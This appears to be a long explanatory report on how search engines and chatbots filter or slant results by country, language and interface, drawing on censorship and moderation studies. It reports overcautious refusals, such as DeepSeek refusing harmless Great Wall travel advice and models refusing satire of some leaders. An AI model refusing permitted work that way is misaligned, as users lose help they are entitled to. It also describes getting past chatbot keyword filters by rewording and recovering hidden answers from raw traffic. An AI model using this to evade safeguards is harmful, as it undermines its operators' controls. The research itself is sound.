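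Other studies did record the sources. *Generative Engine Optimization* (2025), an earlier paper by Chen, Koudas and two colleagues, translated 100 English shopping queries into Chinese, Japanese, German, French and Spanish. Google's results for the English and translated queries shared few websites, with a Jaccard overlap of mostly 0 to 0.1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, reused the same websites across languages much more often. This makes answers more consistent, but an agent may miss facts reported only in the local press.

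AI tools can also cite fewer sources when answering in less widely used languages. In *Sources of Truth*, Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews three mental health questions in seven languages. ChatGPT cited an average of 17.5 sources in English but 4.3 in Twi, a language of Ghana, and it cited none in a third of its Twi answers. Perplexity cited about the same number of sources in every language.

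Only 3.3% of the citations for questions in Twi and Nepali were to websites with the matching national domain ending, compared with 38% for Japanese and Spanish. That measure misses pages in the user's language on foreign websites, such as the Spanish section of MedlinePlus, an American government site. When Nguyen and colleagues counted those pages too, the share for Twi rose from 2.5% to 37.6%. But a page in the user's language may still have the wrong local information. For example, a Spanish page written for Americans may list the wrong crisis line for somebody in Bogotá.

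### Different search engines, different sources

Agents with the same location and language can still get different pages from different search services. Kirsten and colleagues found that 53% of the websites used for Google's AI Overviews weren't among the top ten ordinary Google results for the same query. *Generative Engine Optimization* reports that 15% of Google's results for American car queries came from social media and forums, while a GPT model with web search cited no pages from those sources.

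Naming the search service may not be enough to identify where results came from, because its web and mobile versions can use different sources. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (Zhen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the web and mobile versions of four Chinese services: Doubao, DeepSeek, Tencent Yuanbao and Qwen. The two versions of the same service shared only about half of their source websites. The researchers work for a company in this field.

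### Baidu and Google

In *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search*, Li, Guan and colleagues (2026) compared the AI overviews of Baidu, China's main search engine, with Google's. They machine-translated 500 English queries from Bing users into Chinese, then sent both versions to both engines from Milan between June 20 and July 10, 2026.

Google produced an overview for about 97% of the queries in each language. Baidu did so for 82% of the Chinese queries but only 4% of the English ones, too few to analyze. Li and colleagues pooled the websites displayed in each of the three remaining sets of overviews (Google English, Google Chinese and Baidu Chinese), then calculated the Jaccard overlap between the pools.

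They also measured how similar the answers were in meaning. A language model turned the text of each answer into a list of numbers, or vector, that represents its meaning. The similarity of two answers with vectors **a** and **b** is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖)

Two vectors that point the same way score 1, and unrelated ones score around 0.

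| Sets compared | Shared websites | All websites | Source overlap | Median answer similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Chinese, Google English | 179 | 5,341 | 0.034 | 0.791 |
| Baidu Chinese, Google Chinese | 103 | 3,183 | 0.032 | 0.813 |
| Baidu Chinese, Google English | 25 | 3,095 | 0.008 | 0.701 |

The answers were fairly similar although the sources hardly overlapped. Many of the queries were simple factual ones, such as where the Amur leopard lives, which thousands of websites answer, so similar answers are to be expected. The similarity score is too coarse to show that nothing important is missing. Two accounts of a chemical plant fire could score high even if only one mentioned the eleven deaths. The language model also read only the beginning of longer answers.

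The overlap figures depend partly on pool size. Baidu's pool had 443 websites and Google's Chinese pool had 2,843, so their overlap could not have exceeded 0.16 even if Google had shown every website in Baidu's pool. Of Baidu's websites, 23% also appeared in Google's Chinese pool, but only 6% appeared in its English pool. Li and colleagues sent each query only once, so some of the difference is noise. They also pooled the websites from all queries, whereas Chen and Koudas compared answers one question at a time, so the two studies' figures aren't comparable.

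Baidu relied heavily on a few websites, many of them its own. Its most common source accounted for 27.1% of all references, compared with 6.6% for Google in Chinese. The leading sources included Baidu's encyclopedia (Baike), publishing platform (Baijiahao) and question-and-answer site (Zhidao). A Baidu overview displayed 15 websites on average, but an agent shouldn't count several Baidu services as independent confirmation of a fact, since one company sets the rules for all of them.

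None of this shows censorship by itself. Google's Chinese and English sources overlapped almost as little as Baidu's and Google's Chinese sources did, even though one company supplied both Google sets. The queries were mostly about everyday matters, such as how long to steam artichokes, which a government would have little reason to censor. Baidu also has a commercial reason to send readers to its own services. Results collected in Milan may also differ from what people in China get.

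The study doesn't rule out censorship either, because it wasn't designed to detect it. Chinese state rules require Baidu to remove some results, and a list of sources can't show whether a missing page was removed, ranked too low or never indexed. To tell these apart, a researcher would need to compare results for politically sensitive and harmless queries and check whether Baidu's index contains the missing pages.

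## How search engines and chatbots filter results under state rules

A national firewall usually has to block all of an encrypted site, but a search engine receives the query itself, so it can list the site's recipes and leave out its articles about a protest without causing an error.

Most bluntly, a search engine can return no results for a forbidden query. It can also restrict the results to approved sites, or answer normally but leave out particular links. It can apply any of these rules to everybody or only to visitors from the country whose government or court asked for them. *User Attitudes to Content Moderation in Web Search* (2023) reports that Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo, Yahoo and Yandex all remove some results, and that Google, DuckDuckGo and Yandex also demote some instead of removing them. Companies remove and demote results under their own policies as well as on official orders.

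### How Citizen Lab found 60,000 rules

The most detailed evidence comes from *Missing Links* (2023), a study by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. It covers eight platforms that operate in China: the search engines Baidu, Sogou and Microsoft Bing, the social media sites Weibo, Douyin, Bilibili and Baidu Zhidao, and the online shop Jingdong.

Few of these platforms tell the user about the filtering. Weibo displays a notice when it blocks a search. Bilibili sends an error code that its own pages don't display, so a program could detect the block but a person couldn't. Baidu, Sogou and Bing usually give no sign, so an empty page from them could mean either that results were filtered or that nothing matched.

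To remove this ambiguity, the researchers wrote queries that should always return results. On Bing, a vertical bar means "or", so "microsoft | 习近平" matches pages that contain either "Microsoft" or Xi Jinping's name. Many pages mention Microsoft, so if Bing returns none, the name must be the cause. The researchers then limited the same search to microsoft.com, a site that is accessible in China but unlikely to be on a list of approved sources. If the unrestricted search returned pages and the restricted one returned none, Bing was allowing only approved sites for that name.

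A program then identified the words that triggered the filtering by repeatedly cutting part of the text and searching again for as long as the platform still filtered the query. It repeated this procedure twice more over about three hours before accepting the result. Many rules required several words to appear together. In March 2023, for example, the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for Vladimir Putin, and Baidu began returning no results for queries that contained "arrest warrant", "Putin" and "Xi Jinping".

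Finding the exact trigger also prevents mistakes about why a term is filtered. In 2022 a journalist noticed that Weibo was filtering the English word "potato" along with a Chinese nickname for Justin Trudeau that means "little potato". Weibo was filtering "potato" because it contains "pot", a slang word for marijuana, not because of Trudeau.

Citizen Lab tested 505,903 keywords from blocklists previously found in other Chinese products and discovered 60,774 censorship rules. That total excludes Douyin, which kept blocking the automated searches. It also depends on the keywords tested, since old blocklists wouldn't include new subjects. Citizen Lab therefore began testing text from news articles in January 2023, and found another 4,438 rules on Sogou and 1,493 on Baidu within about three months.

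A separate test of 18,863 well-known people's names found 1,054 that at least one platform filtered. Sogou filtered 282, Baidu 219 and Bing 189. Baidu and Sogou returned an empty page for only two people, the same two on each: Xi Jinping's daughter and a martial artist with anti-China political views. Bing did so for none. For all the other names they filtered, the three search engines allowed results only from approved sites. Citizen Lab points out that this is less obvious to users and gives them less reason to try a competitor.

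### Bing's broader political rules

Bing was the only platform in the study run by a non-Chinese company. Baidu had 559 rules containing the character "Xi" that restricted results to approved sites. Bing had one such rule, but it covered every query containing the character, including searches for an actress called Xi Xue.

Because a count of rules can mislead, Citizen Lab estimated each rule's reach from the number of web pages that contained its keywords. By this measure, Baidu filtered slightly more than Bing overall, and more on pornography, illegal goods and other crime, but Bing filtered more on politics and religion. The measure is rough because it counts the pages that contain a phrase rather than the people who search for it. Still, the result is evidence against the argument that a Western company would offer Chinese users a freer search engine.

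The researchers also took 83 names that all three search engines filtered and checked which of 326 sites each engine would still show. Bing allowed the same 92 sites for every name. Baidu mostly used two lists, one of 70 sites and one of 301, and Sogou's lists had between 13 and 67. Most of the allowed sites were news sites approved by the Chinese state. About one in six of the sites in this experiment didn't load from Toronto, so an agent outside China could get results only from approved sources and then find that some of them block foreign visitors.

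Citizen Lab tested Baidu from Toronto, so Baidu's rules also affect agents outside China. It tested Bing through a VPN in China and knew of no Chinese political censorship in Bing's Canadian results. An agent in Virginia would therefore probably avoid these rules on Bing but not on Baidu. If Baidu still worked this way in 2026, its filter was active when Li and colleagues compared Baidu with Google from Milan, though a question about steaming artichokes is unlikely to have triggered it.

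### Yandex's removals inside and outside Russia

Yandex, Russia's leading search engine, removes some links only for visitors in Russia. DFRLab's *Yandex suppresses Ukraine war information for Russian internet users* (2022) compared searches from Russian and American addresses three weeks after the invasion of Ukraine. A search for facebook.com from an American address returned 932,000 results, but the same search from a Russian address returned none. Meduza, an independent news outlet, and the BBC were also missing for visitors in Russia.

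Unlike Baidu and Bing, Yandex displayed a notice that "some links are missing in the search results" because of Russian law. The Moscow Times (2022) reported the same notice in April, when Yandex dropped results for Instagram and several more news outlets. In May, Novaya Gazeta Europe (2022), whose website Russia had already blocked, reported that Yandex and two other search engines had removed its links too. Yandex cited a law that forbids giving Russian users links to sites on a state register of banned information. It had started such removals before the war, and Reporters Without Borders' *Leading Russian search engine is removing banned sites from its results* connects the earliest ones to a law that introduced fines for search engines.

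An agent can report that notice but can't tell from it which links are missing. If the agent's search tool passes on only the list of results, the agent may not receive the notice.

Court orders can have a partial effect. Before the parliamentary elections of September 2021, a Russian court ordered search engines not to display results for "Smart Voting", an opposition campaign that told people which candidates to support. *A story of (non)compliance, bias, and conspiracies* (2022) found that Google and Yandex both still returned results for the phrase, but Yandex had removed links to the opposition's own pages about it. An agent using Yandex would therefore have found plenty of text about the campaign, but none from its organizers.

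Some gaps in Yandex's results also appeared abroad, so a comparison between countries would miss them. DFRLab searched from an American address for Marina Ovsyannikova, who had interrupted a Russian state news broadcast with an antiwar sign. Yandex returned no pictures of the protest, even when the researchers gave it a widely published image to match. ZOiS (2024) describes a similar gap in early April 2022, when Yandex image searches for the Ukrainian town of Bucha returned no pictures of the killings there but Google searches did. Neither case proves that the state ordered a removal.

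Studies differ on how prominently Yandex ranks Russian state media. *Algorithmically Curated Lies* (2024) examined searches about the false story of American bioweapons laboratories in Ukraine. On Yandex, Russian state-sponsored media made up 89.5% of the results for the Russian query and 38.4% for the Ukrainian one. But *Who Provides the Largest Megaphone?* (2023) used queries trending in Russia and found more state-affiliated media on Google's first page (7.74% of articles) than on Yandex's (3.73%). Google displayed more news of every kind, including 3.45 times as much from a comparison group of foreign and independent outlets. State-affiliated articles outnumbered articles from that group by about four to one on Google and seven to one on Yandex. The two studies are compatible because most trending searches probably don't concern a story the state is promoting.

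Search rankings can also be slanted without a state order. Specialists quoted in the BBC's *Ukraine war* said that pro-Kremlin sites appeared to tailor their pages to Yandex's algorithm, and that Yandex considers users' behavior, so its ranking may partly reflect what Russians choose to read. Yandex's ownership has changed since these measurements. Kravets, Beseler and colleagues write in *The Kremlin-Controlled Search Engine Yandex as a Tool of Foreign Propaganda* that the company announced in February 2024 that it was selling its Russian business to investors with close ties to the Kremlin. Newer data may not show the effect on Russian users. The searches for *SWARM* (2026), a dataset for detecting Russian propaganda, included Yandex but ran in January 2024 from six places outside Russia, where removals limited to Russian visitors don't appear.

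### What Chinese law requires of AI services

China holds internet companies responsible for what appears on their services. The authorities can fine a company or revoke its license, but they let each company write most of its own blocklist, so two companies' lists usually have little in common.

The same approach now covers chatbots. China's interim measures on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values" and not to generate content that could harm national security or that other laws forbid. Before a model can legally operate in China, its company must file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. China Media Project, a research group, reports that the filing must include at least 10,000 unsafe keywords, which the company must update at least once a week after launch.

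Weekly updates let a service filter news more recent than its model's training. In August 2025, police in the city of Jiangyou beat people protesting the official response to a bullying case. When China Media Project asked chatbots about the Jiangyou police, Zhipu AI's and Moonshot AI's chatbots refused immediately. DeepSeek began an answer about the protests and then deleted it. Baidu's chatbot, Ernie, responded to the phrase "Jiangyou police beat people" with what looked like pre-written text calling the phrase inaccurate because police officers protect people. ByteDance's Doubao gave information about the bullying but also suggested changing the subject.

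### Tracing the filters in five chatbots

Chatbot users usually can't tell whether the model declined a question or a separate filter blocked it. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues distinguished the two by reading the traffic between Chinese chatbot services and their own browsers. Their paper, *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, appeared at NDSS, a computer security conference, in February 2026.

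The researchers worked with three experts on Chinese censorship to write 80 questions likely to trigger it, each in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. From March 9 to 16, 2025, a program typed each of the 240 versions five times into each of five chat services, for 1,200 conversations per service. Web search was on, and each conversation was new. The researchers decrypted the traffic on their own machines and compared what the server sent with what the browser displayed.

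They found filters at four stages:

1. **Input.** The service rejects the question before searching or writing anything.
2. **Before search results arrive.** Baidu-Chat sometimes wrote its search queries and then stopped without sending any results.
3. **After the search.** Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek and Kimi sometimes sent the list of results to the browser and then blocked the answer before it began.
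4. **Output.** The service starts to send an answer, and a filter then cuts it off, replaces it or hides part of it.

| Service | Company | English | Simplified Chinese | Traditional Chinese | Questions blocked at least once (of 240) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | Baidu | 59 | 61 | 66 | 186 |
| Kimi | Moonshot AI | 37 | 39 | 41 | 117 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 28 | 30 | 30 | 88 |
| Qwen | Alibaba | 16 | 24 | 22 | 62 |
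| Doubao | ByteDance | 3 | 5 | 6 | 14 |

These rates are high because the researchers chose questions to provoke blocking, so they don't measure how often blocking happens in ordinary use. The differences between companies are more informative, since all five operate under the same law.

If the input filter on DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi or Doubao rejected a question once, it rejected it in all five runs. All four services rejected "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" when asked in Chinese. Output filters were much less predictable because they react to what the model writes, which can vary between runs. Across the services, they intervened in all five runs for only 29 of the 349 questions they affected. DeepSeek often deleted its answer to "Who is the leader of China?" because the answer contained Xi Jinping's name.

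The filters seem to look for particular words. Every question rejected at the input stage contained a word or combination of words that triggered the filter by itself. The researchers got past the input and output filters for every blocked question by changing the wording or spelling.

The services also applied the filters outside China. The researchers ran the main test from the United States and smaller checks from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, where input blocking was just as consistent. They didn't test from mainland China, so the filtering there may differ.

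### Does searching cause the blocking?

DeepSeek answered far fewer questions when it searched the web. The table leaves out conversations that a service blocked at the input stage. "Answered" means only that no filter was triggered, so refusals written by the model count as answered.

| Service | Completed a search | Answered after a search | Answered without a completed search |
|---|---|---|---|
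| DeepSeek | 15% | 22.4% | 88.3% |
| Kimi | 81% | 67% | 90.9% |
| Doubao | 60% | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| Qwen | 98% | 94.7% | 80% |
| Baidu-Chat | 89% | 65% | 2.2% |

Forbidden material in the search results may have set off DeepSeek's filter, but the subjects of the conversations could also explain the gap. DeepSeek itself decided when to search, and it did so in only 15% of these conversations. If it searched mainly for recent political events, and those were also the most censored subjects, the same gap would appear even if searching had no effect.

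Results from the other services are inconclusive. Kimi resembles DeepSeek, while Baidu-Chat and Qwen show the opposite pattern. Qwen's 80% comes from only about 20 conversations. Baidu-Chat's 2.2% covers conversations in which it wrote search queries but didn't complete the search. The filter itself had interrupted the search in 28.6% of them, so blocking partly determined which conversations were in that group.

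Searching causes some blocking. Kimi and DeepSeek sometimes block a conversation after the search results arrive but before the answer begins. Turning search off removes that step, and the researchers found that the underlying model would then answer. These blocks occurred in only 4.1% of DeepSeek's conversations with a completed search. In another 73.5%, the filter interrupted DeepSeek's answer. The search results may have contributed by putting sensitive names into the answer, or the question could have led to those names anyway.

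The sites in the search results explain little about which conversations were blocked. DeepSeek's filter blocked 85% of conversations with Wikipedia among the sources (28 of 33), but it also blocked 78% of all conversations with a completed search. Qwen also retrieved Wikipedia pages often, but only 9% of those conversations were blocked.

The paper's figures for DeepSeek also conflict. The percentages in the table imply more than 200 blocks at the output stage, but the paper's overall count allows only 143. The exact rates may therefore be wrong, although the gap is large.

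A better test would ask each question repeatedly with search forced on and with it forced off. The researchers' published data might already allow a weaker version, limited to questions for which DeepSeek searched in some of the five runs but not others. Until someone runs either test, the safest reading is that sensitive questions probably prompted many of the searches, and that searching added an unknown amount of blocking.

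### What an agent would receive

An agent might research a question through one of these chatbots' websites, or it might run on the chatbot's underlying model. The study tested only the websites, so responses through a developer API could differ.

The most useful response is an explicit error. Qwen rejected forbidden questions with status code 400 and a message that included "data-inspection-failed" and the stage at which the block occurred. DeepSeek and Kimi also labeled their blocks as content filtering, but they returned status code 200, so an agent that checked only the code would miss the label. DeepSeek's website showed only a sentence saying that the subject was beyond its scope.

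Doubao sent its refusal, "Sorry, I can't answer your question", as an ordinary answer. A separate pop-up suggested changing the subject, but an agent that saved only the answer text would miss this sign of filtering and couldn't tell whether the refusal came from a filter or from the model's training.

Baidu-Chat's shortened answers are the most misleading. In one example from Ablove and colleagues' slides, the server sent a full answer about Mao Zedong's Cultural Revolution, but the browser displayed only the first sentence, which said the revolution had radically changed Chinese society and led it from an agricultural to an industrial civilization. The hidden text described a campaign to seize power and a switch from academic to ideological teaching in schools. An agent reading the page would get one grammatical sentence, with no error message or other sign that text was missing.

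What an agent can retrieve therefore depends on how it reads the response. A program that reads the incoming data could keep Baidu-Chat's whole answer, and often most of an answer that DeepSeek or Qwen later removed from the screen. If the service blocked the answer after a search, the program would also have the links. The slides show Qwen's response to a question about mass surveillance in China. The server sent links to Wikipedia, Human Rights Watch and MIT Technology Review, then a detailed answer, then an error that replaced the answer on the screen. The companies could fix these leaks at any time.

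Even an unblocked answer depends on the sources the service chose. Baidu-Chat's results included a link to baidu.com 45% of the time, and 22% of Doubao's results came from Toutiao, its parent company's news platform. But the five services also retrieved pages from sites that the Great Firewall blocks, including Wikipedia and The New York Times. Users in China could get that content through the chatbots if no filter removed it.

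Developers can avoid these filters by downloading an open model, such as DeepSeek's, and running it on their own servers with a different search engine. The company then can't update a keyword list or delete an answer halfway through. The downloaded model still keeps any refusals and slant it learned in training.

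## How model answers differ by country and language

AI models can give different answers to the same question even without the keyword filters that Chinese chatbot services add. Four possible causes are easy to confuse: the user's location, the language of the question, the developer's home country, and the interface. The interface can be an app or website, an API, or a copy of the model run on the user's own servers from downloaded weights (the numbers a model learns in training).

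If someone in Shanghai asks DeepSeek's app in Chinese about a protest, and someone in Berlin asks Claude about it in German through the API, the two queries differ in location, model, language and access method.

Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues tried to separate the effects of country and language in *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, presented at NDSS in February 2026. They wrote 1,118 prompts that they expected models to handle cautiously, covering politics, religion, sexuality, hate speech and general dangers such as bomb-making. They translated the prompts into 13 languages and collected more than 700,000 answers from 15 models. They queried eight of the models through online APIs, using VPN connections in 12 countries. They ran the others on their own servers, and tested DeepSeek V3 both ways.

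The study distinguishes hard moderation (an outright refusal) from soft moderation (an evasive, partial or misleading answer). Soft moderation is a very broad category. When the researchers gave Gemini the statement that gay people are a burden to society, it disagreed and explained why. They counted this as soft moderation because the model hadn't engaged with the user's opinion, though many people would call it a direct answer.

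The measured rate also depends heavily on which model labels the answers. A classifier that the researchers trained for this task labeled 53.9% of answers as softly moderated, while Gemini and ChatGPT labeled about 16% of the same answers that way. Two people checked more than 12,000 of the classifier's labels and found 91% of them correct, but they used the same broad definition as the classifier. The rates are therefore more useful for comparing models, places and languages than for estimating how much information users are denied.

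### The user's location

Russia had the highest overall moderation rate, 33.0%, compared with an average of 29.8%. This small gap may be due entirely to which models were available there, rather than to how any model treats Russian users. Only DeepSeek, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok 2 answered requests from Russia, while the OpenAI and Google models returned a message that the country was unsupported.

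The mix of models available in a country matters because Claude 3.5 Haiku had the highest moderation rate in the study (38.4%) and GPT-4.1 had the lowest (20.6%). Even if both models ignored location, a country with access to both would average 29.5%, and a country with access only to Claude would average 38.4%. Russia's rate was significantly higher than every other country's except Cuba's and Iran's, where only DeepSeek answered. But the models available in Russia moderated political prompts 15% less than average, which is evidence against the idea that they were applying Russian political censorship.

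Comparing one model across countries avoids this problem. A preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated more than 50% of the prompts about German politics when they were sent from India, about 35% when sent from Germany and about 29% when sent from Brazil. The gap between India and Brazil is too large to be random noise. But Lipphardt and colleagues chose this example because it was among the most sensitive to location, so it isn't typical. They also drew half of the prompts in each set at random, so the prompts sent from India and Brazil may not have been the same.

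The researchers checked each VPN server's country against a location database, but a company may still treat a VPN address differently from a home connection. A local user would also be more likely to use the app than the API.

If location affects the answers, the cause is probably the company's online service and not the model's weights. The researchers ran Qwen 2.5 on their own servers, added a location to the prompts, and found no significant change in moderation. All the models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and their developers have since released newer ones, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to what an agent would get today.

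### The language of the question

The study's abstract uses a difference between languages as an example of variation "across locations": models softly moderated 14.3% of German prompts and 24.9% of Zulu prompts. But the full figures show that German prompts got the most outright refusals.

| Language | Hard moderation | Soft moderation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | 8.9% | 24.9% | 33.8% |
| German | 13.3% | 14.3% | 27.6% |
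| Portuguese | 6.6% | 15.8% | 22.4% |

Lipphardt and colleagues suggest that models are overcautious in Zulu because they have seen little Zulu text. Poor comprehension could produce the same result, because the researchers count irrelevant replies and requests for clarification as soft moderation. A model that misunderstood a machine-translated Zulu prompt would therefore appear to be evading it. The researchers also link the German refusals to Germany's strict rules on content, but they didn't test this explanation.

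The language of a prompt can also lead a model to answer for the wrong country. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, gave seven American and Chinese models 60 short prompts about public rules, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage", without naming a country. When they told the models to give a single answer, 74.5% of the answers to English prompts assumed American rules, and 53.3% of the answers to Chinese prompts assumed Chinese rules. All seven models showed the same tendency. A Chinese speaker in Germany could therefore get an answer about the wrong country's unemployment insurance, even where nothing is censored.

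### Censorship bias

Censorship can affect a model even if its developer has never dealt with a censor. If a government removes criticism from the web, a model later trained on what remains learns from a slanted sample. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, call the result censorship bias.

Western models are almost certainly trained on some censored text. Many developers use Common Crawl, a public archive of more than 250 billion web pages. Ahmed and colleagues searched it for 326 websites known to follow Chinese information controls, including government sites and state media, and found content from 325 of them. This count doesn't show how much of a model's training text comes from those sites.

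To test for the bias, the researchers asked the same question in both Chinese scripts, keeping the wording the same. People in mainland China mostly write in Simplified characters, while people in Taiwan and Hong Kong mostly use Traditional ones. If a model associates each script with the text it was trained on in that script, its answer to the Simplified version should be closer to what Chinese censors allow.

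The clearest example came from asking ChatGPT, in Simplified and Traditional Chinese, to "tell me about the Uyghur people", a mostly Muslim minority in northwestern China. The answer in Simplified Chinese described farming, music and festivals, and mentioned "some tense relations" with the Han majority. The answer in Traditional Chinese described surveillance, camps and genocide.

Ahmed and colleagues asked seven Western models about censored keywords, imprisoned dissidents and other sensitive subjects, and about 491 random nouns for comparison, repeating each question ten times. They then used a classifier trained on Baidu's encyclopedia and the Chinese Wikipedia to label each answer as closer to censored or uncensored Chinese text. In a separate test, the classifier sorted 91% of news articles correctly.

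GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and two Gemini models gave significantly more censored-looking answers in Simplified Chinese than in Traditional. Llama also showed a difference for random nouns, which suggests that something other than censorship contributed to its result, so the results for GPT-4o and the two Gemini models are the best evidence of censorship. The two Claude models showed the opposite pattern, with almost no censored-looking answers in Simplified Chinese and many in Traditional.

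The paper concludes that all seven models showed evidence of censorship bias, partly because it counts any significant difference in refusals as evidence, whichever script had more. Together, the models refused 9,835 times in Traditional Chinese and 7,850 times in Simplified, although censored training text would most obviously produce more refusals in Simplified. The evidence for censorship bias is stronger for particular models and measures than for all seven models as a group.

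### State media in training data

Governments also add text to the web. Waight, Yang and colleagues traced Chinese state text from training data to model answers in *State media control influences large language models* (Nature, 2026). They started with about 730,000 articles that the Chinese state had scripted for newspapers or selected for Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. They then searched CulturaX, a public training dataset made largely from Common Crawl, for long passages that also appeared in those articles.

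About 3.1 million Chinese documents in CulturaX matched, or 1.64% of the total, which is around 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so removing those sites from the training data would leave most of the copied text in place.

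Commercial developers don't publish their training data, so the researchers tested whether models had memorized state-media text. They gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words of distinctive phrases from that text, and the models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases.

Next, the researchers tested whether such text changes a model's answers. They trained copies of Llama 2, an open model originally trained on little Chinese text, on different sets of Chinese documents. A copy trained on 6,400 state-scripted articles gave answers in Chinese that were more favorable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Unscripted articles from state-controlled news outlets on the same subjects had a weaker effect. The original model described China as autocratic, but a copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles described it as a democracy.

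This is the best evidence that training on state-produced text can slant a model's answers. It probably overstates the effect on commercial models, which are trained on far more Chinese text of other kinds.

As expected, the commercial models' answers were more favorable to China's government in Chinese than in English. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in both languages, after translation into one language. They judged the answer to the Chinese question more favorable 75.3% of the time, and saw no difference on questions about other subjects. In an example from ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), ChatGPT said China generally isn't considered a democracy when asked in English, but when asked in Chinese, it said the answer depends on the definition of democracy.

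To see whether this happens elsewhere, Waight and colleagues compared answers about 37 countries in English and in each country's main language. They chose languages with at least 70% of their speakers in one country, so that its media would supply much of the text in that language. The less press freedom a country had, the more its own language tended to produce favorable answers about its government. This part of the study used 6,051 prompts, of which 4,941 concerned the 37 countries. *AI models can't hallucinate away Chinese censorship*, a Fortune article (Osmonbekov, 2026), attributes all 6,051 to those countries.

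The comparison between countries shows only a correlation. Countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways, including how much text their people put online. A more favorable answer also isn't necessarily less accurate, since the English answer could be too harsh. The researchers got similar results when they used Chinese or Spanish instead of English as the baseline. They found no evidence that governments had set out to influence chatbots.

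The models in the paper were old by the time it appeared, so co-author Messing reran the main tests on newer ones. Across 38 countries, less press freedom was strongly associated with more favorable answers (a correlation of −0.89). The newer models had also memorized much more of the state text. Better models evidently haven't solved the problem, and they may reproduce propaganda more faithfully.

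### Models developed in China

Chinese developers use some of the same training text, but they must also follow China's rules for AI services. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, tried to separate the two influences. They asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics through APIs, generally in 100 separate conversations per model.

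| Model, asked in Chinese | Refused | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek | 36% | 22% |
| Ernie Bot | 32% | Between 8% and 22% |
| ChatGLM | 10% | 8% |
| American models | 0% to 3% | 6% to 10% (GPT models only) |

When a model refuses to answer, the user at least knows that something is missing. DeepSeek refused less often than BaiChuan but gave completely wrong answers much more often. In one case, a Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

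The models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but that gap was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. This suggests that censored training text isn't the main cause of the refusals, because if it were, a model should refuse much more often in Chinese. The gap between Chinese and American models also shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, so weaker technology is unlikely to explain all of it.

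These results suggest that Chinese developers restrict their models to comply with the law. Pan and Xu caution that their study doesn't establish this, because they observed finished models and couldn't vary the regulations. ChatGLM, which came out before China's generative AI rules took effect in August 2023, refused far less often than the other Chinese models, but its academic origins could explain the difference equally well.

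DeepSeek refused even a harmless request for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because an inscription on nearby rocks praises Mao Zedong.

A model's country of origin doesn't reliably predict how often it moderates other subjects. On prompts about sexuality in Germany, Lipphardt and colleagues found moderation rates of 54.4% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 6.9% for GPT-4.1, both American models.

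### App, API or downloaded weights

DeepSeek V3 can be used through the company's API or run locally from downloaded weights, so the two versions can be compared directly. The abstract and conclusion of the paper from Lipphardt and colleagues report more moderation in the local copy, but its results section gives soft moderation rates of 26.8% online and 23.2% locally.

The results section is more likely to be right, because its other figures show the same pattern. On prompts about religion in China, for example, the online version moderated 41.4% of answers and the local one about 24%. An extra filter in DeepSeek's online service could explain the gap, though hard moderation was slightly more common in the local copy (4% compared with 3.5%). Running the model locally reduced the moderation but left most of it in place, so much of it must come from the model itself.

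The evidence that websites moderate more than APIs is weaker. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 100 sensitive prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 through both the website and the API. GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two of the researchers then judged which answer in each pair was more moderated.

| Judge | Gemini: website more | Gemini: API more | ChatGPT: website more | ChatGPT: API more |
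|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 18 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 6 | 78 | 5 |

The paper concludes that websites consistently apply stricter moderation, but the researchers' own judgments show a gap of only two prompts in 100 for each model. If each unequal pair were equally likely to go either way, a gap at least that large would occur more than half the time. Claude's judgments show a much larger gap, but they rarely matched the researchers'. The classifier from the earlier study found more moderation on ChatGPT's website but less on Gemini's.

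The length of the answers may also have confused the judges. ChatGPT's website answers were about twice as long as its API answers, which left more room for both warnings and information. An agent's developer should still test the interface the agent will use, since answers that differ this much in length can also differ in content.

A company could also make a separate version of its chatbot for one country, with different instructions or training. Tests of the international API wouldn't reveal what that version leaves out.

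### Criticism of foreign leaders

American models sometimes treat criticism of one government differently from criticism of another, even when the user, language and interface stay the same. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Researchers for the Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked the models in English, from Australia, for protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and governments.

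On average, the models refused 34% of requests about Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, which punish criticism of the authorities, and 14% of requests about Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. Claude Sonnet 4 was asked five times each for flyers criticizing four heads of state. It refused every request about Xi Jinping and Thailand's king but fulfilled every request about Donald Trump and King Charles III.

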